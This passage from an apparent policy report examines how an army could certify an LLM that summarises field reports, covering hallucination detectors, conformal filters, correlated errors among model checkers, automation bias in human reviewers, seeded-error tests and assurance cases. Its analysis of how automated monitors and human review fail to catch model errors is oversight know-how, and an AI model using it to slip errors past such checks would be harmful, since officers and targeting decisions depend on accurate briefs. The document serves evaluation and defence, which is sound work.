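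The choice of questions also affects the result. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about fictitious artworks and papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline questions about the fictitious items and to guess about the obscure ones, perhaps because their training data contained just enough about the obscure items to make a guess worthwhile. A test that uses only invented enemy units could therefore overstate how well a chatbot abstains when an officer asks about a real but little-known unit.

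### Detectors that look for signs of guessing

One kind of detector runs the model several times on the same reports and measures how much the answers disagree. It first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "heading north" and "northbound" count as one. It then calculates the semantic entropy, where *p* is the share of runs in each group:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If all ten runs have the trucks heading north, the entropy is 0. If six have them heading north and four south, it is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two answers. The detector blocks claims whose entropy is above a threshold, on the reasoning that details the model invents tend to change from run to run, while a fact in the patrol report should stay the same.

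The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model always reads "NMC" as "destroyed", all ten runs agree and the entropy is 0. The repeated runs in the main test would show how common such mistakes are. Running the model ten times also takes about ten times as much computation.

Another kind of detector uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. Developers collect activations from claims that people have marked as true or false, then train a small classifier to distinguish true claims from false ones. The classifier adds little delay, but it requires access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models rarely give. It would also need retraining whenever the army changed models. Because a classifier might learn to recognise one battalion's jargon instead of false claims, testers should train it on reports from some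 battalions and test it on reports from others.

Vendors often summarise a detector's performance with its AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The brief writer's filter, which catches 80 per cent of false claims and blocks 5 per cent of true ones, would have an AUROC of about 0.96 if the scores for true and false claims followed bell curves of equal width. Despite this high score, the filter misses the limit by a factor of five, and tightening it enough to meet the limit would block about 27 per cent of true claims. The certifier therefore needs to know what share of false claims the filter catches and what share of true claims it blocks at the threshold the army will use.

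### Conformal filters and their guarantee

Conformal methods come closest to what certification requires, because they remove claims from the output until it meets a stated error level. They work in four steps.

1. People label every claim in a set of calibration briefs as true or false, and a scoring model rates how well the reports support each one.
2. For each calibration brief, testers note the score of the highest-scoring false claim. A cut-off at that score would have removed every false claim in the brief.
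3. Testers sort these scores. With *n* briefs and a permitted failure rate of *α*, they choose the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. For 99 briefs and a failure rate of 10 per cent, that is the 90th lowest.
4. In use, the filter deletes every claim that scores at or below the cut-off.

The probability that a new brief contains no false claims is guaranteed to be at least 1 − *α*. This guarantee holds even if the scoring model is poor, but the filter then has to delete more true claims.

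The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new brief and the calibration briefs were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption would be reasonable if testers drew all the briefs at random from the same weeks, but it fails when a new battalion joins or the fighting intensifies. The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce too lenient a cut-off.

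The guarantee covers whole briefs. If errors are independent, the brief writer's limit corresponds to about 98.3 per cent of briefs having no false claim. For that rate, the formula requires at least 60 calibration briefs, and with exactly 60, the worst one sets the cut-off. If errors cluster, the few bad briefs could each contain several false claims and push the total over the limit. To rule that out for briefs of equal length, testers would need a failure rate of 1 in 1,200 briefs, which requires at least 1,199 calibration briefs.

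Chen and colleagues tested such filters on biographies, maths problems and search questions. At strict settings, the filters often deleted the whole answer, and the usual measure counts an empty answer as correct. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many answers still contain a claim, and how often those answers are free of errors. A certifier should require both figures.

They also deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption. When they calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on another model's output, accuracy could fall below the promised level, most clearly in maths. Accuracy fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored the promised level but left far more answers empty.

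Even a change of settings can invalidate the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models at different temperatures and levels of quantization, which means rounding a model's parameters so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Filters calibrated under one setting and run under another were less reliable than their calibration suggested, even on the same tasks. A contractor who quantized the brief writer to run it on a smaller server could therefore invalidate the guarantee without changing the filter.

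The method does not address some other faults. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which applies conformal methods to the choice of evidence, warns that when a search fails, the assumption that the evidence is there no longer holds. Deleting claims can also leave a brief that makes little sense. If the filter removes "the bridge is down" but keeps "so the convoy turned back", the reader can't tell why the convoy turned back. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a method that steers the model towards well-supported text instead of deleting claims afterwards. This method met the chosen level with more useful output, especially where claims depended on one another.

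For the brief writer, a certifier should ask for results from windows after the calibration period, on the hardware and settings the brigade uses. If the share of clean briefs has dropped below the promised level, the guarantee no longer holds for the brigade's work.

### Training models to admit ignorance

A developer can train a model by rewarding it for answering "I don't know" and penalising it for wrong answers. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests would serve as the reward. This training changes the model itself, so an army that buys the finished product can't switch the effect off for a test. Only the developer can compare versions with and without the training.

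General training on human preferences is not a reliable way to reduce hallucination. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its effect on hallucination as still debated. The developer usually trains a reward model to predict which answers people will like, and people may like a plausible answer that isn't true. Fan and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement training made models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

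Training that makes a model reason before answering has mixed effects too. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more often than the ordinary version, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

Specialist training can make a model hallucinate far more often. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared a general model with versions that had extra training on financial material. When the input contained little information, the general model invented no currency amounts, but one of the specialised versions did so in 96.7 per cent of cases. Supplying explicit figures reduced that rate to between 59 and 90 per cent, depending on the data. A version with further training, including in numeracy, still invented amounts in 85 to 95 per cent of cases when given the figures.

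The test had only 240 cases, and it covered finance rather than intelligence. But a contractor might well train the brief writer's model on old briefs to teach it the army's style, and the model could also learn to include a vehicle count in every brief. The contractor can still run the original model, so the army should require it to test the original and trained models on the same windows. If a developer won't share a before-and-after comparison for its own training, the certifier should give the training no separate credit and rely on the finished system's measured rate.

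### Two checks can miss the same errors

A vendor whose filter catches 80 per cent of false claims may propose adding a second one that also catches 80 per cent. If the filters failed independently, both would miss only 20 per cent of 20 per cent, or 4 per cent, which would almost bring the brief writer within its limit. But filters built on similar models tend to miss the same claims.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

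Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among newer models used as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the design-effect formula, the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

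*ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an official news article by Lopez, presents the choice of three chatbots on GenAI.mil as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". But if all three agree on a false answer, an officer could easily become more confident in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

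Models' errors don't always overlap this much. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on programming. That may still be more than chance. If two judges each got a tenth of the items wrong, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 5 per cent of the items that either got wrong. None of these studies tested filters on field reports, so the army has to measure the overlap itself.

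Testers collect claims that people have marked as false, run both filters on each one, and count the results. For 200 false claims, the counts might look like this.

| | Second filter catches | Second filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| First filter catches | 146 | 14 |
| First filter misses | 14 | 26 |

Each filter misses 40 false claims, or 20 per cent. If the filters were independent, about 8 claims would get past both, but 26 do, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, like that of the three judges. Together the filters therefore catch 87 per cent of false claims instead of 96. If they wrongly block different true claims, they remove nearly 10 per cent of true claims, almost twice as many as one filter alone. In that case, about 0.29 per cent of the delivered claims are still false, which is three and a half times the limit.

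A different kind of checker might help more than a different company's model. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. But the small models were less accurate, and adding them to a panel didn't always improve its vote. Checkers with different designs can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with judges of another type and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. Using the two types in sequence brought only small gains.

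A check that doesn't use a language model might do better. For example, a simple program could compare every grid reference and time in a brief with those in the reports. It couldn't detect a false claim about intent, but it wouldn't overlook a wrong digit the way a language model tends to. The joint count would show how much the program added. That count should also include the officer who reviews the brief, because the errors that two checks miss may also be the hardest for a person to see.

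### The Pentagon's claim about Google Search

The War Department doesn't appear to have published any measurement to support the claims it made when it launched GenAI.mil. It said that retrieval and Google Search make the system's outputs reliable, and that grounding "dramatically reduces" the risk of hallucination.

A large reduction is plausible. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with web search reached 95.1 per cent accuracy on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. In their own test, they also found that search can halve a model's hallucination rate. But about three in ten of Claude's claims were still hallucinated with search, which few people would call reliable. They didn't test Gemini with search, because their judge couldn't open the links that Google's service returned. The most relevant public test therefore provides no evidence about the product in the release.

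BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some servicemembers worried the default use of cached Google results could corrupt the platform's data, but they had no measurements either.

The department could settle the matter fairly cheaply by running the same version of Gemini on a few hundred real staff tasks with no grounding, with official documents only, and with official documents and web search. Testers would need to report the results for each type of task separately and repeat the test with ChatGPT and Grok. Web search would probably help with questions about published regulations, but it could introduce errors into a summary of field reports, because the web has no record of what a patrol saw that morning and may still describe a destroyed bridge as open.

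## Measuring whether operators catch false output

The brief writer's limit of one false claim in 1,200 depends on a guess that reviewing officers catch 80 per cent of false claims. An army has to test human review, like any other safeguard, to know how well it works.

There are reasons to expect a lower figure. A language model writes a false claim as fluently as a true one, so the wording gives no warning. Officers also tend to consult a system about things they don't know, so they have to look up an answer to find out that it is wrong. Martell warned Congress about the mental effort of this checking.

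Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that separates the resulting errors into following wrong advice and missing problems that the machine didn't flag. A watch officer could make both errors with the same brief by accepting a false claim about trucks and not noticing that the brief leaves out a destroyed bridge.

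### Experiments with soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. A supposed AI or human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadet could change the answer. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians of similar age and education. (A lower figure for the cadets, 3.9 per cent, also counts trials in which the advice was right.)

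Cadets presumably caught fewer than 92 per cent of the errors, because some of those who didn't switch had already made the same mistake. The picture also contained everything the cadets needed to check the advice, and they committed to an answer before seeing it, whereas an officer reviewing a brief starts with the machine's version.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure seems to include trials in which cadets had the right answer from the start and kept it.

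Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was said to have "undergone extensive testing", and in 4.6 per cent when testing was said to be still under way. Deferring more to a tested adviser is sensible if it is better, but officers who get the same message from a certificate might review briefs less carefully. An army should therefore measure the catch rate among officers who believe the system is certified.

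Israeli results also suggest that soldiers don't simply obey machines. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and that more detailed information removed the difference. The researcher warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

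Willingness to approve a strike is different from skill at finding a false statement. Someone who is suspicious of a machine that proposes an attack may still trust its summary of a patrol report. Participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* were more easily misled. They made simulated decisions about whom to kill and then heard random advice from a robot, and their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent in both experiments.

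### Wrong advice from language models

No published experiment appears to have measured how well soldiers review text from a language model. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where professionals also read long documents under time pressure.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted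 difference of 14 points. The loss on the three flawed cases was probably larger, since the average includes three cases with sound advice. The errors lowered scores despite the training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

Citations can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, read a language model's answer with its sources, and then answered again. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When a doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6 per cent of the time. Doctors did so in 92 per cent of cases (23 of 25) when they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in 34.8 per cent (8 of 23) when at least one seemed to. The numbers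 are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. The brief writer could still mislead operators in the same way, because it attaches a report number to every claim.

Experience helps operators catch false output, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Inexperienced readers were correct in 79.7 per cent of readings when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

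A certifier needs to know what share of wrong AI results do harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that adopting a wrong AI result did harm in 12 of 5,264 pathologist readings, or 0.2 per cent, but that rate is low mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. It was wrong in 120 of the readings, so about one wrong result in ten did harm.

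A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested two cues meant to reduce the bias. It gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them with planted errors. Some doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, averaged from the assessments of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Because they saw both cues together, it is unclear which one helped. If the three models shared an error, the light could show green beside a false claim.

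Explanations are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more as checking becomes harder. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also helps. A watch officer can't write every brief first, but the brief writer could display the exact sentence from the patrol report beside each claim.

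### Running a seeded-error test

The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour, which is a useful starting point. Testers must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its normal range, and the test strategy must include a plan for evaluating people and machine as a team. The manual gives no method for measuring how often users notice errors, and it sets no pass mark. "Unexpected behaviour" is a poor description of a hallucination, because a brief with a false claim looks like any other brief.

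Planting false claims would give testers a number. For the brief writer, they could do it over ten days of an exercise.

1. Testers collect consequential false claims that the system has really produced and that its automatic filter missed. These should include subtle faults, such as a dropped "probably", as well as invented regiments.
2. They insert one such claim into every tenth brief, at random, after markers have checked the rest of the brief. At 200 briefs a day, this gives 200 planted claims among 40,000.
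3. The usual watch officers review the briefs during their normal shifts, including nights, with their other duties still to do. They have agreed to take part in a study, but nobody tells them that it involves planted errors.
4. Testers record which planted claims the officers catch, which true claims they wrongly delete or change, and how long each review takes.

MedPath's record of the Pakistani trial describes similar precautions. The researchers planned errors subtle enough to mislead but obvious enough for a trained doctor to find, shuffled the cases to hide any pattern, and used markers who didn't know which group a doctor was in.

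The catch rate is the share of planted claims that officers catch. The false rejection rate is the share of true claims that they wrongly remove or change. *From Text to Trust* (2025) similarly measures over-reliance only where the AI was wrong and under-reliance only where it was right. Both rates matter in war. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system.

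Tests need realistic time pressure because time limits what officers can check. If six officers on eight-hour shifts did nothing but review the 4,000 claims delivered each day, they would have 43 seconds for each claim. A catch rate measured at three minutes a claim would be a poor estimate of the catch rate at that headquarters.

The frequency of the planted errors also matters. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The Pakistani trial planted errors in half of its cases. One planted claim in 200 is far rarer, but it is still six times the rate of hallucinations allowed by the brief writer's limit. Officers may therefore be more alert in the test than in service. Testers could plant fewer claims in later rounds and see whether the catch rate falls.

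Suppose officers catch 160 of the 200 planted claims. The measured rate is 80 per cent, but testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is above about 75 per cent. Using that lower figure tightens the limit from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 1,500. The uncertainty is greater if a few officers account for most of the misses, so testers should also report how much the catch rate varies between officers.

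They should also compare three arrangements on the same windows of reports: officers writing briefs alone, the AI brief writer alone, and officers reviewing its briefs. The Pentagon's Mystic Depot project asks for a similar comparison. This matters because adding a person to a good system doesn't always improve the result. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement when doctors had access to GPT-4, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI did improve doctors' performance, but doctors with AI didn't automatically outperform the AI alone.

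For the brief writer, the comparison would show whether reviewers remove more false claims than true ones, and whether review is worth the time it takes. It wouldn't establish what error rate is acceptable, which depends on the harm a false claim could do.

### What a lower catch rate costs

If officers catch 50 per cent of false claims instead of 80, the limit tightens from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 3,000, as calculated earlier. Testers then need to mark about 9,000 error-free claims instead of about 3,600. The table adds three catch rates close to those that Chanda and colleagues found among doctors. These rates are only a guide to what officers might achieve.

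| Reviewers catch | Highest acceptable rate | Error-free claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 92% (no source seems to support the error) | 1 in 480 | 1,400 |
| 80% (the original guess) | 1 in 1,200 | 3,600 |
| 65% (all wrong answers) | 1 in 2,100 | 6,300 |
| 50% | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 35% (a source seems to support the error) | 1 in 3,900 | 11,700 |
| None | 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 |

These sample sizes assume that errors are independent. With the clustering assumed earlier, the required sample rises from 9,000 claims to about 26,000, which would take 1,300 hours to mark. Improving the review may therefore take less work than proving a stricter limit.

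If the army approved a system at 1 in 1,200 and then learned that its officers catch only half of the false claims, the staff would be receiving 2.5 uncaught consequential falsehoods every 30 days instead of one, even though the brief writer had not become less accurate.

The catch rate may also fall over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to supervise it, and that users who must keep approving requests stop paying close attention. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from office work and programming. An army could repeat the seeded test after six months to check whether its watch officers' catch rate has fallen.

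### How a false claim gains false confirmation

All these figures describe one officer checking one brief against the original reports. In a larger staff, the brief becomes a source for other documents, whose readers may never see the original reports.

Suppose a patrol reports four trucks outside a warehouse at 06:10, with their cargo covered. The brief writer states that the trucks delivered ammunition and cites the patrol's report. The watch officer opens the report, sees that the trucks, warehouse and time match, and approves the claim.

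At noon, the brief writer receives the morning brief along with the new reports and repeats the claim. A system at division headquarters then combines both briefs with documents from other units. It cites the briefs instead of the patrol's report, so the claim is no longer linked to the only people who saw the trucks. Because the two briefs agree, its summary says that "multiple reports" indicate an ammunition store.

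By evening, the warehouse appears on a draft target list as an ammunition depot, with two supporting sources. The targeting officer opens the fused summary, finds the same claim and approves the entry. All the sources trace back to one patrol that saw no ammunition.

If three reviewers each caught 80 per cent of false claims independently, fewer than one in 100 would get past all three. In this chain, the second and third reviewers compare the claim with documents that already contain the error, so they catch almost none of the errors that the first reviewer missed. The brief writer's use statement excludes target nomination, but when someone copies a sentence from a brief, the exclusion isn't copied with it.

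Researchers have raised similar concerns outside the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that when AI agents run business processes, a wrong judgement can become embedded in later steps. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the risk that a model repeats a doctor's suggestion as though it had reached it independently. Similarly, if an analyst tells a chatbot that the warehouse might be a depot, the chatbot could present that suspicion as a finding.

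Testers can measure this in an exercise by planting a false claim in a brief and tracking the claim until the target list is complete. They would count how many later documents repeat it, and how many present the repetition as confirmation. The obvious remedy is to attach the original report's number to the claim in every document and count only original reports as sources. The two briefs about the warehouse would then count as one source.

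Some errors are omissions, which officers can't find by checking the statements in a brief. War on the Rocks (2026) warns of a "triage trap", in which AI-enabled workflows narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. Testers should therefore also delete a few important facts from briefs and see whether officers notice. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure such errors, because their cadets could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

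### Does a human in the loop make certification unnecessary?

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who wrote during the Iran campaign that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". If that is so, one might argue that a false claim can't do harm until a responsible person has accepted it, and that the army should train that person instead of certifying the software.

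The military experiments give this argument some support, since neither the cadets nor the Israeli personnel were especially credulous. A human decision also leaves somebody accountable. But the argument assumes the person has the time and information to find the error. In the same statement, Cooper said AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. War on the Rocks reports an official goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If a team of 20 shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The article also says the department lacks operators trained to catch a fluent model's fabrications.

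The same assumption has shaped policy. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that systems which recommend targets have escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly presume they preserve human judgement. Cyber defenders seem less confident in human review. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), they ranked over-reliance on language models as a bigger concern than hallucination, although most still wanted a human in the loop.

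The hallucination rate would matter even if reviewers were excellent. If officers caught 95 per cent of false claims but the brief writer hallucinated on 1 per cent, three consequential falsehoods would still get through every 30 days, three times what the staff agreed to tolerate. An army that relies on its officers to catch errors is claiming a catch rate, and it should have to prove that rate, just as a vendor would have to prove the catch rate of a filter. Until it does, the brief writer's limit should stay at one false claim in 6,000.

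## What the certificate states and when it lapses

By this stage the army would have a hallucination rate for the brief writer, results for its filter and a catch rate for its officers. These numbers alone don't show that the system is acceptable for a brigade staff, so someone has to set out how they combine, and someone else has to check that reasoning for mistakes. The army can then sign a certificate, which is valid only while the system and its workload stay much as they were during the tests.

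### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its author makes a claim, explains why the evidence supports it, and lists the known doubts. Engineers sometimes call these doubts "defeaters" because the argument fails if one proves correct.

British forces have long required cases of this kind for safety, including one for the RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the safety case had been the best chance to find the design flaws behind the fire, but missed them. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe, and they left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open. An army could easily make the same assumption about a chatbot that a million people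 already use.

Browne and Bailey propose that military AI systems pass five "gates" before fielding: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. Justified confidence requires documented tests and a clear understanding of how the system fails, but not perfection. For alignment, they suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing shows no violation of set constraints. That wording would be too loose for hallucination, because a clean result means little without the number of claims the markers checked.

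A short case for the brief writer could start from the claim that, in its certified use, the system lets through an average of no more than one uncaught consequential falsehood every 30 days. Five smaller claims support it. The evidence is invented, and it assumes that officers caught 170 of 200 planted claims when the seeded-error test was repeated, slightly more than the first time.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Where a reviewer would attack |
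|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 1,200 delivered claims is hallucinated | Markers found none in 10,400 claims from 520 briefs | Markers may have missed some, and the assumed clustering of errors is a guess |
| Officers catch at least 80 per cent of false claims | They caught 170 of 200, so testers are 95 per cent confident of at least 80 per cent | Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones |
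| The staff receives at most 200 briefs a day, and 5 per cent of claims are consequential | Logs from an exercise | A war may be busier |
| The system in service is the one that testers tested | Version records and a contract clause on changes | The vendor may change a hosted model without telling anyone |
| Someone will notice if any of this stops being true | A daily audit | A small rise in errors could go unnoticed for months |

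Under the certificate's first three statements, the system makes 6,000 consequential claims in 30 days. Five are false, and the officers miss one of those five. The last two statements are meant to keep the result valid after the certificate is signed.

Only about 520 of the 10,400 claims were consequential. Finding no errors in 520 claims shows only that the error rate for such claims is below about 0.6 per cent, which is seven times the limit. If the rate were that high, about seven consequential falsehoods would get through every 30 days. The overall test can't rule this out, so the army needs either a separate test of consequential claims or an audit that concentrates on them.

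The reviewer could also ask what happens when several assumptions fail at once. Suppose heavy fighting doubles the number of briefs, the model hallucinates twice as often because it has more reports to read, and hurried officers catch only half of the false claims. Each change alone looks tolerable, but together they raise the number of uncaught consequential falsehoods from one to ten every 30 days. Testing on average days would miss this failure, which occurs when the staff most needs accurate briefs.

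Statistical confidence is a smaller problem. The case relies on two bounds, each at 95 per cent confidence, so the army can be only about 90 per cent confident that both hold.

The author doesn't have to remove every doubt before the army fields the system, but the official who accepts the risk should see the remaining doubts in writing, next to the evidence, and know which of them nobody has tested.

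### A specimen certificate

The certificate condenses the case into a page or two that a brigade can use. All the entries below are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact release and build, with a digital fingerprint of the model file |
| System prompt | Version 17, attached in full |
| Document store | Typed field reports from the past 12 hours; no web access; search software version 3.1 |
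| Settings | Temperature, length limit, level of quantization and server type, as tested |
| Permitted use | Condensing field reports into short briefs for trained watch officers, up to 200 a day |
| Excluded uses | Nominating targets, clearing strikes, changing the protected-site list, answering from memory, feeding other software without review |
| Hallucination rate | None found in 10,400 claims; 95 per cent upper bound 1 in 1,200 |
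| Hard cases | 40 hallucinations in 1,000 claims, reported separately |
| Abstention | Leaves blank 3 per cent of template lines that the reports could fill, and 94 per cent of those they could not (hard cases) |
| Omission | Leaves out 5 per cent of consequential facts |
| Mitigations relied on | Citation checker, at a fixed threshold; review by a watch officer with the original reports open |
| Operators | Trained on the system's known errors; seeded-error test repeated every six months |
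| Known doubts | Consequential claims undertested; performance in heavy fighting unknown |
| Expiry | 12 months after signature, or earlier if a trigger occurs |
| Triggers for retesting | Any change to the model, prompt, filter, search software or settings; a new report format; more than 200 briefs a day for a week; a failed audit |

The system prompt belongs on the certificate because a single instruction can change the error rate, as it did for GPT-5-mini. New reports enter the document store all day, so the certificate has to specify the rules for what enters the store rather than its contents.

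Officers won't read most of this table, and the West Point experiment suggests that what they do read could make them check less carefully. Each screen should therefore carry a plain warning. At the certified limit, about three of a day's 4,000 claims would be false, so "expect up to three false statements a day" would be more useful than "no hallucinations found in testing."

### What carries over from aviation

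Aviation is furthest along in certifying machine learning. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second edition of its non-binding guidance, a concept paper on systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications in November 2025. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint process standard, ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), which is still a draft.

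Neither document was designed for large language models. The draft standard concentrates on models that developers train on labelled examples before service and then leave unchanged. An army could leave a language model unchanged, but the model has learned mostly from unlabelled text. EASA's concept paper covers a wider range of learning methods, but it too calls for the applicant to define the system's operating conditions precisely and to show that the training data covers them. The vendor of a general-purpose chatbot can do neither for a brigade's field reports.

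Several ideas still carry over. EASA asks applicants to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. This is close to the use statement on the specimen certificate. Both documents keep training data separate from the data for final verification. Aviation authorities already classify design changes as minor or major and scrutinize the major ones more closely.

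Aviation's kind of evidence carries over less well to language models. Regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so aviation depends heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and built the system. An army that buys a closed language model has little such evidence. Its certificate depends on a sample of the system's output, and when the system changes, the sample no longer describes it.

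### When the model changes

Browne and Bailey warn that an AI system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" after retraining or as its performance drifts. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing likewise treats testing as a continuum that includes fielded systems, instead of a series of separate events. Neither deals with the cost of repeating a large test.

Marking takes about three minutes a claim. Second opinions, disputes and preparation could bring that to five (again an illustrative figure), so 10,400 claims would take about 870 hours, or five full-time analysts for a month. Building a new set of windows adds more months. If the vendor replaced its model every six weeks, retesting each version in full would take about 7,500 hours a year, or about four people working full time. The brigade would also spend much of the year waiting for results on a model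 that the vendor was about to replace.

The simplest way to keep a certificate valid is to freeze the model version. An army can do this with an openly published model on its own servers, where the model will change only when the army decides to change it. A hosted commercial model is harder to freeze. The June presidential memorandum bars vendors from making material changes without the government's approval, but a vendor can still retire an old version, and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that a model can also become unavailable for political reasons. Freezing also means forgoing improvements, and it conflicts with the department's aim of fielding new models within 30 days. Even with a frozen model, the certificate will become outdated as the reports change.

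A smaller paired test would compare the old and new versions on the same windows. It could start with hard cases, which produce enough errors to compare. Suppose that on 1,000 hard-case claims the new version fixes five of the old version's errors and makes 15 new ones. If the two versions were equally good and errors were independent, a result this bad for the new version would occur about 2 per cent of the time, so the army should reject the update. The comparison takes about 83 hours. It can't show that the new version meets the limit, since a model may get better at damaged grid references and worse at ordinary reports.

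To establish the limit in less time, testers could run the new version on all 520 original windows and mark only the claims that have changed. If 80 per cent of its claims have the same meaning as claims that markers have already checked, about 2,080 would need marking, which would take about 173 hours. A clean result would support the same bound as the first test, provided that nobody had tuned the new version to those windows. The matching has to be strict, because software that treated "carrying ammunition" and "probably carrying ammunition" as the same claim would miss one of the errors the test is meant to find. Testers would also save less time if the army switched vendors, because a different model would select and word its claims differently.

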